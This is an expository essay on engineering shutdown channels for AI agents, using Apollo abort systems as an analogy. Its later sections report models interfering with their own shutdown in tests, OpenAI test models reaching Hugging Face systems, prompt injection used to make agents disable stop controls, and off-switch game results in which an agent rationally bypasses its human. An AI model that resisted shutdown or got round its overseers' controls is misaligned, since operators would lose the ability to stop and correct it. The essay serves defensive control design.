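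## How does stopping software differ from cutting a metal tie?

Once explosives had cut the three ties between Apollo's command and service modules, nothing on board could rejoin them. Stopping software raises problems that Apollo's designers did not have to plan for. A stopped program can restart automatically a second later. The agent may also have passed its work to other programs, left a task half done, or gained access to the controls meant to stop it.

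### A stop has to last

Companies usually have a second program watch an important one and restart it after a crash, because most crashes are accidents and customers want the service back. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs in containers, follows a written target such as "keep three copies running". If an operator ends one copy in an emergency, Kubernetes starts a replacement, just as it would after a crash.

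A shutdown channel therefore has to stop what is running now and change the record of what should be running. One method is a stop flag, a setting stored outside the agent's machine that every copy of the runtime must check before each step. The flag stays on until a named person clears it. NASA's fix for the looping relays in the Apollo 13 test similarly kept the power off once it was cut.

The flag works only if every copy of the runtime checks it, and an old version might not. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) puts the check in the services that carry out the agent's actions. Each permission carries the number of the period in which the operators granted it. To stop the agent, the operators close the current period and tell every service to refuse permissions from it. A restarted copy may still hold its old permission, but the services will refuse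 it.

Zhu and Wang tried this with a scheduled action in a small set of tests without real outside services. The action still went through when the operators only cancelled the task, and when they closed the period without notifying the service. Once the service received its instruction, it rejected the action, even after a restart.

Restarting an agent from saved work can also make it repeat actions. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the stop controls of seven frameworks and protocols for building agents. In two of them, LangGraph and CrewAI, going back to an earlier point reruns every later step. If one of those steps paid an invoice, the agent may pay it twice. Giving each payment a unique reference number lets the bank recognise and refuse the duplicate.

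### Hundreds of ties

The payment agent might start a sub-agent for each supplier, and each sub-agent might have its own key and scheduled jobs. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* notes that "Killing the parent does not recall the children," so stopping the main agent leaves the sub-agents, their keys and their scheduled jobs in place.

The number of paths matters even when each one has a backup. Suppose that two independent channels can cut each path, and each channel fails one time in 100. Both fail on a given path one time in 10,000. If there are *n* paths, and they fail independently of one another, the probability that at least one survives is

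1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*

For three paths, this is about 0.0003. For 200, it is about 0.02, or one shutdown in 50. To make 200 paths as safe as three, the operators would need channels that failed about once in 800 attempts.

If all 200 paths depended on the same two channels, they would survive or fail together. The chance of any surviving would fall back to one in 10,000, but if one survived, all 200 would.

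Operators can use this by sending every payment through one gateway. Two independent ways of closing the gateway are then enough to stop payments from any number of sub-agents. But the gateway must be the only route to the bank, because any key that works without it would create another path to cut.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends limiting how many sub-agents can run at once. It also recommends that the coordinating agent pass a shutdown signal to its sub-agents, and that every agent have a time limit so that it ends by itself if it loses its parent. The time limit matters most when the coordinating agent has frozen and cannot pass on the signal.

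*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes another approach, in which every sub-agent's credential derives from a single one at the top. Revoking the top credential invalidates all the others, so the shutdown does not depend on the agent's cooperation. Zhu and Wang point out two gaps in relying on credentials. A job may never check its credential again after a service accepts it. And if a sub-agent works for two departments, cutting off everything beneath one department's agent would also stop legitimate work for the other. Operators need a record of whose authority each job is using.

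They also need to know that the stop has reached every place where it must act. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with eight tool gateways that each kept a copy of an agent's permissions. The researchers revoked the permissions by sending a message to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the message, but the researchers had blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. Those four gateways then admitted all 112 requests sent to them, out of 225 in total.

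The share of about one half comes from the experiment's design, so it does not show how often revocation fails in practice. The experiment does show that an acknowledgement can be genuine while half the gateways remain open. In a further test, a working agent chose its own requests after the revocation. When the message reached every gateway, they refused all 31 of its later requests. When it reached only some, 344 of the agent's requests got through, and 145 changes to files or databases followed. A status page for the payment agent should therefore show "stopped" only after every gateway has confirmed that it is refusing requests, and "unknown" if any gateway has not replied.

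### What a stop cannot take back

A shutdown may come at any point in an agent's work, and by then the bank may have accepted a payment or a supplier may have read an email. The company can ask for the money back or send a correction, but these are new actions that may fail.

An AI agent can take more actions between the stop command and its effect. Zhan and colleagues found that most frameworks can only request that work in progress stop. Microsoft's AutoGen finishes handling the current message before stopping. OpenAI's kit for building agents can cancel some tools the next time they pause to wait for something, but it cannot stop others. CrewAI limits time and the number of steps but has no stop command.

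An agent's mistakes can also spread to other agents before anyone stops it. Zhan and colleagues demonstrated this with an assistant that answered questions and controlled a desk lamp. A planning agent gave the assistant a faulty schedule. In the later of two test conditions, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, and without intervention the assistant sent 13 more wrong lamp commands. Blocking the schedule at its source prevented none of them, because the assistant had already read it and kept it in memory.

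Stopping the assistant as well prevented all 13 commands, but nobody got any answers. The researchers' own system, Airlock, records which agents have read what. Its more selective mode withdrew only the assistant's permission to use the lamp. This also prevented all 13 commands, but the assistant still gave about 33 answers per run that drew on the bad schedule. An override this narrow is suitable only if the remaining errors are harmless.

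Even a stop that takes effect at once can do damage. Suppose the payment agent pays an invoice and then marks it as paid in the company's ledger. If the stop comes between these steps, the money has gone but the ledger still shows a debt, and an employee may pay it again. A database can avoid this problem for its own records by grouping changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. But the bank and the ledger are separate systems, so the agent should record each payment before making it. After a stop, someone can compare that record with the bank's.

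An immediate stop ends the program wherever it is. In an orderly stop, the program starts nothing new, finishes or reverses the current step, saves a record and then ends. Apollo's separation was orderly in this sense, because the system cut power to the wires a tenth of a second before the guillotine cut them.

An orderly stop needs a working runtime and lets the agent finish its current step, which operators may want to prevent. Operating systems therefore usually offer both an orderly stop and a forced one. One command lets a program clean up before it exits, and another ends it immediately. Kubernetes starts with the orderly stop and forces the program to end if it is still running after a set time, normally 30 seconds. An AI agent could be stopped the same way, provided that something outside its runtime enforces the deadline.

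The right deadline depends on what the agent is doing. "Off" is not always the safer state, as Apollo's escape tower showed, and one agent may need several different safe states at once. The table adds office heating to the payment agent's duties.

| What the agent does | Safer state after a stop | How to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Sends payments | No further payments leave | Block them immediately at the bank |
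| Updates the ledger | Every entry is complete | Allow a few seconds to finish, then force a stop |
| Answers suppliers' emails | New messages wait for an employee | Withdraw permission to send, but keep receiving |
| Controls the heating | A simple thermostat holds a fixed temperature | Switch to the thermostat before stopping the agent |

The operators have to make these choices before the agent starts work, because they may have no time during an emergency to find out what each tool leaves behind.

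### Permissions that run out

An Apollo charge needed a pulse of current to fire, so the tie stayed whole if the pulse never arrived. Most stop commands have the same weakness, because the agent carries on if the message gets lost. Expiring permissions avoid this because the agent needs a regular signal to continue.

The payment agent could have a pass that expires after one minute. Halfway through that minute, its runtime requests a new pass from a renewal service, which issues one only if nobody has ordered a stop. The bank's gateway checks the pass's expiry time before every payment. To stop the agent, the operators tell the service to issue no more passes, and within a minute the gateway refuses the agent's payments. The operators don't have to contact the agent or the gateway. This is fail-safe, like the cadmium rods in a CANDU reactor, which drop when their power fails.

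In Liu and colleagues' experiment, expiring permissions would eventually have closed the four gateways that the revocation message never reached. Operators can use both methods, with a revocation message for speed and expiry as a backup that still works if a failed network link blocks the message.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, applies the idea to sub-agents. A sub-agent's permissions lapse within a provable time limit once its parent stops sending a regular signal, or heartbeat, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents. A parent that has gone wrong may still be sending heartbeats, so the operators' own service should sit at the top of the chain, where they can use it to cut off every agent below.

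With a one-minute pass, an agent can act for up to a minute after the decision to stop it, or longer if the gateway's clock runs slow. An agent that makes ten requests a second could make 600 in that minute. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that an agent's extra permissions should end when their time runs out or when the agent has used up a budget, whichever comes first. If each pass allowed only five payments, the agent could make at most five before it needed a new pass.

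Expiry also doesn't stop a job that a service has already accepted, unless the service checks again before carrying it out. A bank might accept a payment on Monday and send it on Friday, after the pass has expired. *Always-On Agents* describes a method that repeats the checks at the moment of action and refuses to act if conditions have changed since approval.

The main drawback is that a long outage of the renewal service stops even agents that are working properly. If runtimes renew their one-minute passes halfway through and keep trying, every agent can survive an outage of up to 30 seconds, but an outage of more than a minute stops them all. One-hour passes would let every agent survive a half-hour outage, but a dangerous agent could then continue for up to an hour after someone tried to stop it.

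Agents that relied on Google's login and permission service for one-minute passes might have stopped repeatedly during its outage of June 2025.

A second renewing service would reduce the risk of a false shutdown if either service could issue passes. But operators would then have to stop both services from issuing passes to shut down an agent. A failed shutdown would become more likely, because a fault in either service could keep it issuing passes. Apollo's designers faced the same tradeoff with their relays.

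### An agent that can reach both channels

A relay fails because of wear, heat or vibration, regardless of the purpose of the relay it is paired with. An agent chooses its actions based on its task and what it finds while doing it. If it can access both of its shutdown channels, it can disable both for the same reason.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had reached Hugging Face's systems.

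Thorstad thinks the shutdown tests are weak evidence that models generally resist shutdown. None of the tasks in the most extensive study involved serious harm, and the resistance that persisted after clearer instructions came largely from one of 13 models. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. These findings are a good reason not to assume that agents will usually resist, but a weaker reason to leave the controls within their reach, because even rare interference can outweigh the benefit of a second channel.

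Suppose again that each of two channels fails one time in 100, so that both fail by chance one time in 10,000. If the agent also has a one in 1,000 chance of disabling every channel it can reach, the total risk is about 11 in 10,000. Adding a third channel within the agent's reach would only lower the risk to about 10 in 10,000. Putting one of the original two channels out of reach instead would cut it to about 1 in 10,000, since that channel would still work 99 times in 100 after the agent had disabled the other.

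An agent can disable a shutdown channel without wanting to survive. It only has to treat shutdown as an obstacle to its goal, according to the Stanford article. A coding agent asked to find out why a service keeps stopping might mistake the stop flag for a bug and remove it.

The dependency map for the payment agent listed what each channel needs to function. The operators need a second map, showing who can change each channel, to measure how independent the channels are of the agent.

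| Account | Stop flag | Permission to use the bank key | Block at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | No | No | No |
| Software-update account | Yes | Yes | No |
| IT administrator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finance manager | No | No | Yes |

The agent's own account cannot change any of the three channels. But if the company lets the agent install its own updates through the software-update account, the agent can change the first two. Those two then count as one channel against this agent, even if they run on different machines and use different software, and only the block at the bank is still independent.

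The map also has to include indirect access. If the finance manager would lift the block because of an email, an agent that can send email on the company's behalf has some influence over that channel. Permission to grant permissions is another indirect route. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests separate rules, called meta-permissions, governing which permissions an agent may pass on to others.

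*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI changed its controls after the July incident. The company is writing clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. It also built network controls meant to prevent one compromised program or supporting service from opening a route to the internet by itself. This is close to Apollo's rule about single failures, except that the failure here is a deliberate act instead of a broken part. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Unlike an expiring pass, this rule depends on someone acting, because the agent keeps running if nobody responds. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

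One counterargument is that most agents have not resisted their operators, and many failures so far have been ordinary faults. Zhan and colleagues list outdated information and malformed tool results among the routine causes of errors that spread between agents. Reid and colleagues cite two well-known cases, the OpenClaw agent that deleted Summer Yue's email and Replit's coding agent that deleted a live database. In their account, neither agent attacked its stop controls. An ordinary second shutdown channel helps against faults like these, and Yue stopped her agent by going to the computer.

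The reply is a good argument for installing duplicate channels now rather than waiting for a defence against a hostile agent. It is less useful for predicting what more capable agents will do, and Reid and colleagues warn that the public record mostly contains the most dramatic incidents. The routine causes listed by Zhan and colleagues also include prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. An outsider could use this to make an otherwise reliable agent interfere with its own shutdown channels, so keeping those channels out of the agent's reach also protects against people.

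### Would the agent leave the switch alone?

Restricting an agent's access to its shutdown channels limits what it can do to them, but does not determine what the agent would do if it had access. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines that question with a model of one robot and one human. The robot can act immediately, bypassing its off switch, or it can switch itself off, or it can propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but is uncertain what that is.

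Suppose the payment agent is considering an invoice that it estimates has a 70 per cent chance of being genuine. Paying it is worth 10 to the company if the invoice is genuine and costs 20 if it is fraudulent. Paying at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent waits for a manager who always judges correctly, she allows the payment only if the invoice is genuine, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average and the agent does best by leaving the switch alone.

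If the manager is wrong one time in five about either kind of invoice, waiting is worth 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 6 = 4.4, which is still better than acting at once. But if the agent is 95 per cent sure that the invoice is genuine, paying at once is worth 8.5 and waiting only 7.4. A confident agent with a fallible manager therefore has a reason to bypass her, even though its goal is to do what is best for the company.

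The agent has a reason to wait because it is uncertain and trusts the manager's judgement. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different version of the game. When the human is not fully rational, the robot keeps its switch only if it is uncertain. Making an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants is no easy solution, since it also makes the agent less useful, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show. They also acknowledge that the human in their model is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

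Even a perfectly rational human may not be enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a human asks an assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, while new code is worth −5 on the old system and 5 on the new one.

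If the assistant always waits for approval, the human does best by approving only when she has the new system, which is worth 1 on average. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code at once and asks only about new code. Old code can do little harm, but a human with the old system would wrongly block it because she could not tell which code she was approving. So even an assistant that shared all her aims would bypass the switch in half of all cases.

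These models describe agents that calculate the value of each choice, which today's language models may not do. They also assume that the switch works whenever the agent leaves it alone, while the relay arithmetic assumed that nothing would tamper with the relays. Operators need a switch that works and that nothing tampers with. Even an agent that would always accept the manager's decision will keep paying invoices if her stop command never arrives.

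## How should a false shutdown be weighed against a failed one?

A failed shutdown of an AI agent usually does more harm than a false one, but making one rarer tends to make the other more common. Apollo's designers faced the same trade-off with launch aborts. The crew would probably die if the rocket broke up with the spacecraft still attached, but if the escape system pulled them off a healthy rocket, NASA would lose the mission and put three people through a needless and dangerous manoeuvre.

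### How Apollo decided to abort

The emergency detection system monitored the Saturn V during launch and could start an abort by itself. According to IBM's *Apollo-Saturn Emergency Detection System Description* (1966), the main design principle was that no single failure inside the system could cause an abort or prevent a necessary one. Johnson's first criterion has the same two parts.

An abort was automatic in two kinds of emergency, when the rocket rotated too fast or when two of the five first-stage engines lost thrust, because the rocket could break up before anyone reacted. *Knowing When to Stop* (Fussell and Rahaman, 2018) gives the same reason for automating some aborts on crewed rockets in general.

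Three gyroscopes measured the rotation about each axis, and at least two had to show a rate above the limit before an abort began. For roll, the limit was 20 degrees per second. Each engine likewise had three pressure switches. A false alarm from one sensor was therefore not enough to start an abort, and the other two could still start one if a sensor was dead.

The detection system called for an abort by cutting the current in three wires, which ran to the spacecraft through separate cables from the top of the rocket. This current held six relays in position, three in each of the spacecraft's two main sequencers, as Godfrey, Mathews and McDivitt explain in *Analysis of Apollo 12 Lightning Incident* (1970). A sequencer acted if at least two of its relays released and a 30-millisecond timer ran out.

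A rocket that broke up would cut the same wires, so no sensor had to detect the breakup. This saved the capsule in the escape test of 19 May 1965, known as BP-22 after its mock-up spacecraft. NASA had planned the abort for 112,000 feet, or about 34 kilometres (NASA, 1965), when a radio command would open a relay on the booster and interrupt the current (Johnson, 2018). The booster broke up long before that, and the snapped wires interrupted the current instead.

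Voting kept the system from mistaking a single dead wire for the rocket breaking up. The system was important enough to use most of the roughly 100 wires connecting the rocket to the spacecraft, according to the NASA Office of Logic Design.

For slower emergencies, the system lit warning lamps and left the decision to the crew. One gyroscope could light a lamp, but an automatic abort needed two. The crew needed two indications from different sensing systems before aborting by hand. In IBM's example, an engine-failure light and a radio call from the ground reporting the same failure counted as one indication, because both came from the same pressure switches. The light and a drop in acceleration that the crew could feel counted as two.

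NASA was strict about the evidence for a manual abort but did not require a second person to carry it out. With that evidence, the commander could start the abort alone by turning a hand control counterclockwise, according to the *Apollo Operations Handbook*.

### What the lightning did and did not trigger

The timer in the abort circuit helped protect Apollo 12 when lightning struck it. Godfrey and colleagues estimated, on cautious assumptions, that a strike could drive 42 amperes through the abort wiring for ten microseconds. The timer would respond only to a signal 3,000 times as long. The relays that fired the explosives also needed power for milliseconds, which helps explain why no charge went off.

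The lightning strike disconnected the fuel cells, which had less effective protection. Each had a device that disconnected it during an overload. The device was slow by design, taking one to three seconds to react to 300 amperes, but its output passed through an electronic switch that could turn on by itself if the voltage rose fast enough. Godfrey and colleagues concluded that the lightning had probably turned on these switches directly, bypassing the delay.

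A confirmation prompt on an AI agent's stop page would have a similar weakness if another program could send the stop command straight to the runtime. The check has to come at the last step before the stop takes effect, or cover every route to that step.

After the flight, NASA restricted launches in weather likely to produce such strikes and left the abort and explosive circuits unchanged. This reduced the danger of a false abort without making a necessary one harder to start.

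### Disarming a channel

Apollo crews could also prevent a false separation by cutting power to the separation circuit whenever separation could not be needed, as the Apollo 8 commander did with the suspect switches. No false signal can trigger separation while the circuit is disarmed, but someone has to rearm it before separation is needed.

Johnson writes that the Apollo 10 crew were to switch off power to the explosives after discarding the service module, restore it at 50,000 feet, and turn on the automatic landing system at 30,000 feet. Later crews kept the explosives armed throughout the descent. The 1975 crew, who went back to the Apollo 10 checklist, restored the power 20 seconds late and then missed the step that turned on the automatic system.

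A guard against accidental operation could also delay an intended one. Just before Apollo 7 splashed down, its commander closed the guard over the landing system's switch because he worried his knee might hit it. Closing the guard cut the system's power and reset a 14-second timer. When he turned the switch back on in the water, the crew couldn't release the parachutes until the timer ran out.

People can also disarm the wrong system. On 8 February 1974, while preparing to return to Earth, the last Skylab crew meant to cut power to the main engine's steering but opened the circuit breakers for the spacecraft's attitude control instead. The two sets were on the same panel with similar labels, and the crew had not flown the spacecraft for three months. When the commander tried to turn the capsule's heat shield forward, the capsule did not respond. He switched to a direct manual control and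 turned it in time.

If two AI agents have similar names, an operator may stop the wrong one, causing both a false shutdown and a failed one. Clear names and a stop page that shows what each agent is doing help prevent this. If operators suspend an automatic stop during maintenance, they can set the suspension to end at a fixed time so that nobody has to remember to turn the stop back on.

### The arithmetic of voting

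Suppose that each of an AI agent's shutdown channels misses 1 in 100 necessary stops and triggers an unnecessary stop on 1 day in 100. The operators can let any single channel stop the agent or require several to agree. If the channels fail independently, the probabilities are as follows.

| Rule | Misses a necessary stop | Stops the agent needlessly on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
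| Either of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Both of two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Any two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

With either of two channels, the agent stops needlessly about once every 50 days. Requiring both makes that very rare, but the agent then keeps running in about 1 emergency in 50. A vote of two out of three goes wrong only if at least two channels make the same error. If each errs with probability *p*, the probability of this is

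3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For *p* = 0.01 this is 0.000298, so a false shutdown would occur about once in nine years.

Shared errors reduce this benefit. If the errors of three monitors had a correlation of 0.26, as in one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, their majority vote would be wrong at least 27 times in 10,000, compared with 3 times if the errors were independent.

The part that counts the votes can fail as well. Each of Apollo's two sequencers ran its own vote, and the designers connected the relays so that no single relay failure could cause or block the result. If one program counts the votes of an agent's three monitors, a bug in that program can cause a failed shutdown or a false one, even if the monitors work correctly.

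Choosing between these rules also requires an estimate of what each error costs. Let *d* be the probability that the agent needs stopping on a given day, *F* the cost of a failed shutdown and *S* the cost of a false one. The expected daily cost is

*d* × (chance of a miss) × *F* + (1 − *d*) × (chance of a false stop) × *S*

Putting the figures for two channels into this formula shows that letting either channel stop the agent is cheaper than requiring both when

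*dF* > (1 − *d*)*S*

If the agent needs stopping on 1 day in 1,000, letting either of two channels stop it is better than requiring both only if a failed shutdown is more than 999 times as bad as a false one. Requiring two of three channels to agree is better than both of those rules unless the harm from one kind of error, weighted by the share of days on which it could happen, is more than 99 times that from the other. But the operators would have to build and maintain a third channel, which may cost more than it saves.

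### Three agents

An agent that sorts one person's email can stop at almost any time without harm, because the messages stay in the inbox and the owner loses only a few minutes. Suppose a false stop costs $1 of her time, a failed one costs $5,000 in deleted mail, and the agent needs stopping on 1 day in 1,000. Letting either of two channels stop it costs about 2 cents a day on average, while requiring both costs about 10 cents. Two-out-of-three voting would save less than 2 cents a day compared with the either-channel rule, so a third channel isn't worth building. Any single channel, including an ordinary message from the owner, should be enough to stop this agent.

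An agent that changes a database that a company's customers are using needs different shutdown rules during a change than between changes. A false stop between changes might cost $20 in delay, while one during a change might lock customers out and cost $2,000 to repair. If a failed stop could destroy $1 million worth of records, it would cost 50,000 times as much as a false stop between changes but only 500 times as much as one during a change. With the same 1-in-1,000 chance of needing a stop, either channel should be able to stop the agent between changes, but operators should require both channels to agree during a change.

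Voting is worth more here than it was for the email agent. During a change, requiring both of two channels costs about $20 a day on average, and two-out-of-three voting costs less than $1. The dollar figures are invented, but a company could substitute its own.

The operators can also let a single channel block the next change immediately and require a vote only to interrupt a change already in progress. Apollo's abort system made a similar distinction. The escape rocket could pull the crew away at any time, but for the first 40 or 60 seconds after liftoff, depending on the mission, a timer prevented an abort from shutting down the launch vehicle's engines. Without that delay, the vehicle could have fallen back on the launch site and the people there.

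A hospital might use an agent to assign beds and send porters to move patients. A false shutdown at a busy time could delay urgent care, and how much harm it did would depend on whether staff could take over immediately. A failed shutdown could also harm patients, for example if the agent kept sending them to a ward that had closed. Both errors are too harmful for the hospital to accept one in order to avoid the other.

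One nurse should be able to cancel any single instruction or switch the agent to an advisory mode, where staff approve every move. In advisory mode, the agent's information stays available but it can't act on its own. A complete shutdown should require two people or two out of three different monitors, because it cuts off the information to every ward at once.

However, requiring two people makes a failed shutdown more likely. If each of two managers is reachable nine times in ten, both are reachable only 81 per cent of the time. Allowing any two of four managers to order the shutdown cuts the chance of failure from 19 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, provided that a single phone network outage can't cut them all off.

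An agent that helps balance a power system may do damage before two people can confer. Automatic monitors with different sensors should vote on whether to stop it, as Apollo's gyroscopes voted on whether to abort, and ordinary control equipment should then take over in an orderly way. A single human controller should still be able to return the system to manual control, because that replaces the agent rather than leaving the system uncontrolled.

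### When an outsider sends the stop

An attacker can also use a stop command to harm whoever relies on the agent. A criminal could halt a hospital's agent and demand money to leave it alone, or a thief could stop a fraud-detection agent just before stealing from a bank. The stranger who changed his display name and persuaded an agent to shut itself down needed no technical skill.

The obvious defence is authentication, which means checking that the command comes from someone authorised to give it. But the password or code device must then also work before the agent stops. If a login fails 1 time in 100, a channel that already missed 1 necessary stop in 100 now misses about 2. Where either of two channels can stop the agent, the effect on the pair depends on whether they share the login.

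- With no login, both miss 1 necessary stop in 10,000.
- With a separate login for each channel, both miss about 4 in 10,000.
- With one login for both channels, both miss about 101 in 10,000.

Separate logins therefore give up little protection, while a shared login removes almost all the benefit of the second channel.

Restricting who can physically reach a shutdown switch can replace a password. Apollo's commander did not have to identify himself before turning the abort handle, because nobody outside the cabin could reach it. A switch in a staffed control room works the same way, as long as the staff can open the door in an emergency.

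Operators can also limit what an unverified command does. When ground controllers wanted the Apollo crew to abort by hand, their signal lit four lamps in the cabin, and the crew decided what to do. A forged signal would have alarmed the crew but not triggered an abort. Similarly, a company could let any employee pause an agent but require proof of identity before anyone deletes its machine or cancels its credentials.

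An attacker might still send one pause after another. The system should accept every pause, record who sent it, and cut off the account being abused while leaving the other channels open. An hourly limit would be worse, because the attacker could use up the allowance before a real emergency. Restarting the agent should need stronger proof than pausing it, since a false restart could undo a necessary stop.

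### Is pausing cheap?

One view is that stopping an AI agent should always be easy. A pause preserves its work, and operators can resume the agent once they have checked that nothing is wrong, whereas deleted records or stolen money may never be recovered. People also hesitate to use a control that they expect to cause trouble, so if pausing is routine, they are more likely to do it while the problem is still small.

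The opposing view is that this holds only while people can manage without the agent. A company that has handed a job to agents may no longer have enough staff who know how to do it. A stop can also affect far more than one agent, as when a US government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. After several needless stops, operators may disable the automatic channel and not have it when they need it.

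Recent outages show how widespread this dependence has become. On 3 September 2026, services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI failed at overlapping times. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* puts the first reported errors at 6:23 am Pacific time and the last repair at 10:05. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said the likely effects included lost revenue, delayed decisions and disrupted operations, but gave no measured cost.

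Disruptions have also become more frequent. Ookla, a company that tracks internet services, counted the days on which user reports about an AI app exceeded ten times their usual level. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* gives the totals for four major apps as 6 days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. These figures are based on user complaints and don't measure how much work the disruptions prevented.

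An outage is also an imperfect guide to the disruption caused by stopping one agent, because it comes without warning and affects many customers at once, while an operator can usually pause one agent and leave the others working. The September outages are better evidence of what would happen if a provider or government stopped a widely used model.

A backup agent may not make a stop safe. Dai recommended using several models and preparing other ways to do the work, but Ticong (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching models helps little when several services fail at once. SpaceX, which owns xAI, said that a fault at its Memphis data centre had affected both Grok and the companies renting computers from it. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX, although ITPro found no confirmed common cause for the outages. Some people suggested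 that users leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, but OpenAI blamed a routing error.

The case for easy stops is stronger for most agents in use today, because most of their work can wait a few hours. For agents whose work can't wait, it is usually better to make stopping less disruptive than to make it harder. A hospital can let a single nurse take control from the agent if it keeps enough people on each shift who can assign beds by hand. If it cuts those jobs to save money, it can no longer stop the agent safely, and part of the saving should count as a cost of relying on the agent.

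## How can a shutdown channel be tested before it is needed?

The voting examples used an assumed miss rate of 1 necessary stop in 100 for each channel. Operators have to test a real channel to learn whether it does that well. Apollo's engineers could not test-fire the explosive charges installed on the spacecraft, because a charge destroys itself when it fires. They had to test other charges instead.

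### Charges that can fire only once

Proving NASA's goal of 0.9999 reliability with 95 per cent confidence would have taken about 45,000 firings, which Falbo and Robinson judged impractical. Even a test that allowed no failures would have needed about 30,000, because 0.9999^30,000 is about 5 per cent. Each spacecraft carried two of the cartridges that opened the escape tower's steering fins, so testing that type alone would have used enough cartridges for 15,000 spacecraft. Engineers fired about 500 after the cartridge had qualified for flight. If all of them worked, the failure rate was probably below 0.6 per cent, but that limit is still 60 times the failure rate the goal allowed.

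Engineers learned more from each test firing by checking how close a device came to failing. They measured how much current an initiator needed and how quickly it fired, and used this to predict which currents would always fire it and which never would. An initiator that fires reliably on much less current than the spacecraft supplies is more reassuring than one that has only passed at the normal current. The prediction still depends on the spacecraft's initiators being like the ones tested.

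For that reason, inspectors checked every unit without firing it, using X-rays, electrical resistance measurements and leak tests. X-rays showed gaps in an explosive cord poorly because its lead sheath blocked them. Neutrons passed through the lead but not the explosive, so they gave a clearer picture. This advantage disappeared once technicians glued the cord into its holder, because the glue also blocked neutrons.

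Inspectors also fired random samples from each lot, which led them to the alcohol in the detonators. If half of a lot is bad, firing four units has a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one bad unit. If only one unit in 100 is bad, the chance is about 4 per cent. Duplicate charges protect against these rare bad units, since two from such a lot would both fail only once in 10,000 times, but two from the half-bad lot would both fail a quarter of the time. Sampling was therefore best at finding the shared faults that duplication protected against least.

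The extra firing at the Kennedy Space Center before each flight checked whether the lot had been damaged since its approval. Simmons names shipping, handling and storage as the possible causes.

A device could also meet every performance requirement and still be faulty. In October 1971, flame briefly escaped from a parachute line cutter during a lot test. The cutters in that lot met the requirements for timing and cutting, but X-rays showed that in several, the part holding the primer, which starts the ignition, had blown backwards. All earlier cutters had used primers from a single lot. When the supplier began a new lot, it also changed the length of the slow-burning column that set the delay. The combination left a critical joint poorly crimped, and NASA rejected the cutters.

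### Dummy charges and real circuits

The circuits that fired the charges were reusable, so engineers tested them with dummy initiators. A dummy had the same electrical resistance as a real initiator, about one ohm, and when fired it broke the circuit as a burnt-out wire would. One type registered a successful firing only if it received at least 5 amperes for 10 milliseconds. It also registered weaker stray pulses, so engineers could use the same test to check for failures to fire and unwanted current.

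Engineers tested for stray radio energy by fitting the complete vehicle on the launch pad with special initiators, more sensitive than the flight units, and then switching on every transmitter on board and on the ground. If an initiator fired, it visibly expanded a small metal bellows. Falbo and Robinson write that only a real explosive device could imitate the initiator well enough across the range of radio frequencies.

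A dummy could also hide a fault. Relays in the dummies for the command and service modules reacted too slowly to detect very short, strong pulses that could have fired a real initiator, so engineers watched the current on an oscilloscope instead. Another detector used a fuse that was meant to blow if stray current reached it. Some technicians had cut down the wrong type of fuse to fit the holder, and the resulting poor contact made the detector miss currents it should have caught.

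A test under normal conditions can miss a fault that appears only under harder ones. Johnson reports that a lunar module firing circuit failed a check in February 1969 because its wiring took a much longer route than intended and someone had used an old battery with a low voltage. A fresh battery would have supplied enough current to hide the wiring mistake. Johnson recommended testing at the lowest and highest voltages the design allowed.

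The testing itself caused damage. An early dummy needed power from the building to break the circuit after a firing. When that power failed, current kept flowing and damaged the circuits of three spacecraft. In July 1968, engineers found broken wires at explosive connectors that technicians had unplugged and reconnected. Johnson's criteria therefore required access points for checking the circuits, including the initiators' wires after final installation, without unplugging any connector used in flight.

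Faulty test equipment could keep causing damage long after engineers had found the problem. In January 1968, a device that imitated the service module's thrusters produced a voltage spike that ruined a timer. NASA ordered changes, but a year later some of these devices had still not been modified, and their spikes had damaged a power switch on another spacecraft.

### How long a fault stays hidden

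A working channel can hide a fault in its backup, as the docking ring showed. The longer such a fault can stay hidden, the more often both channels will be dead at the same time.

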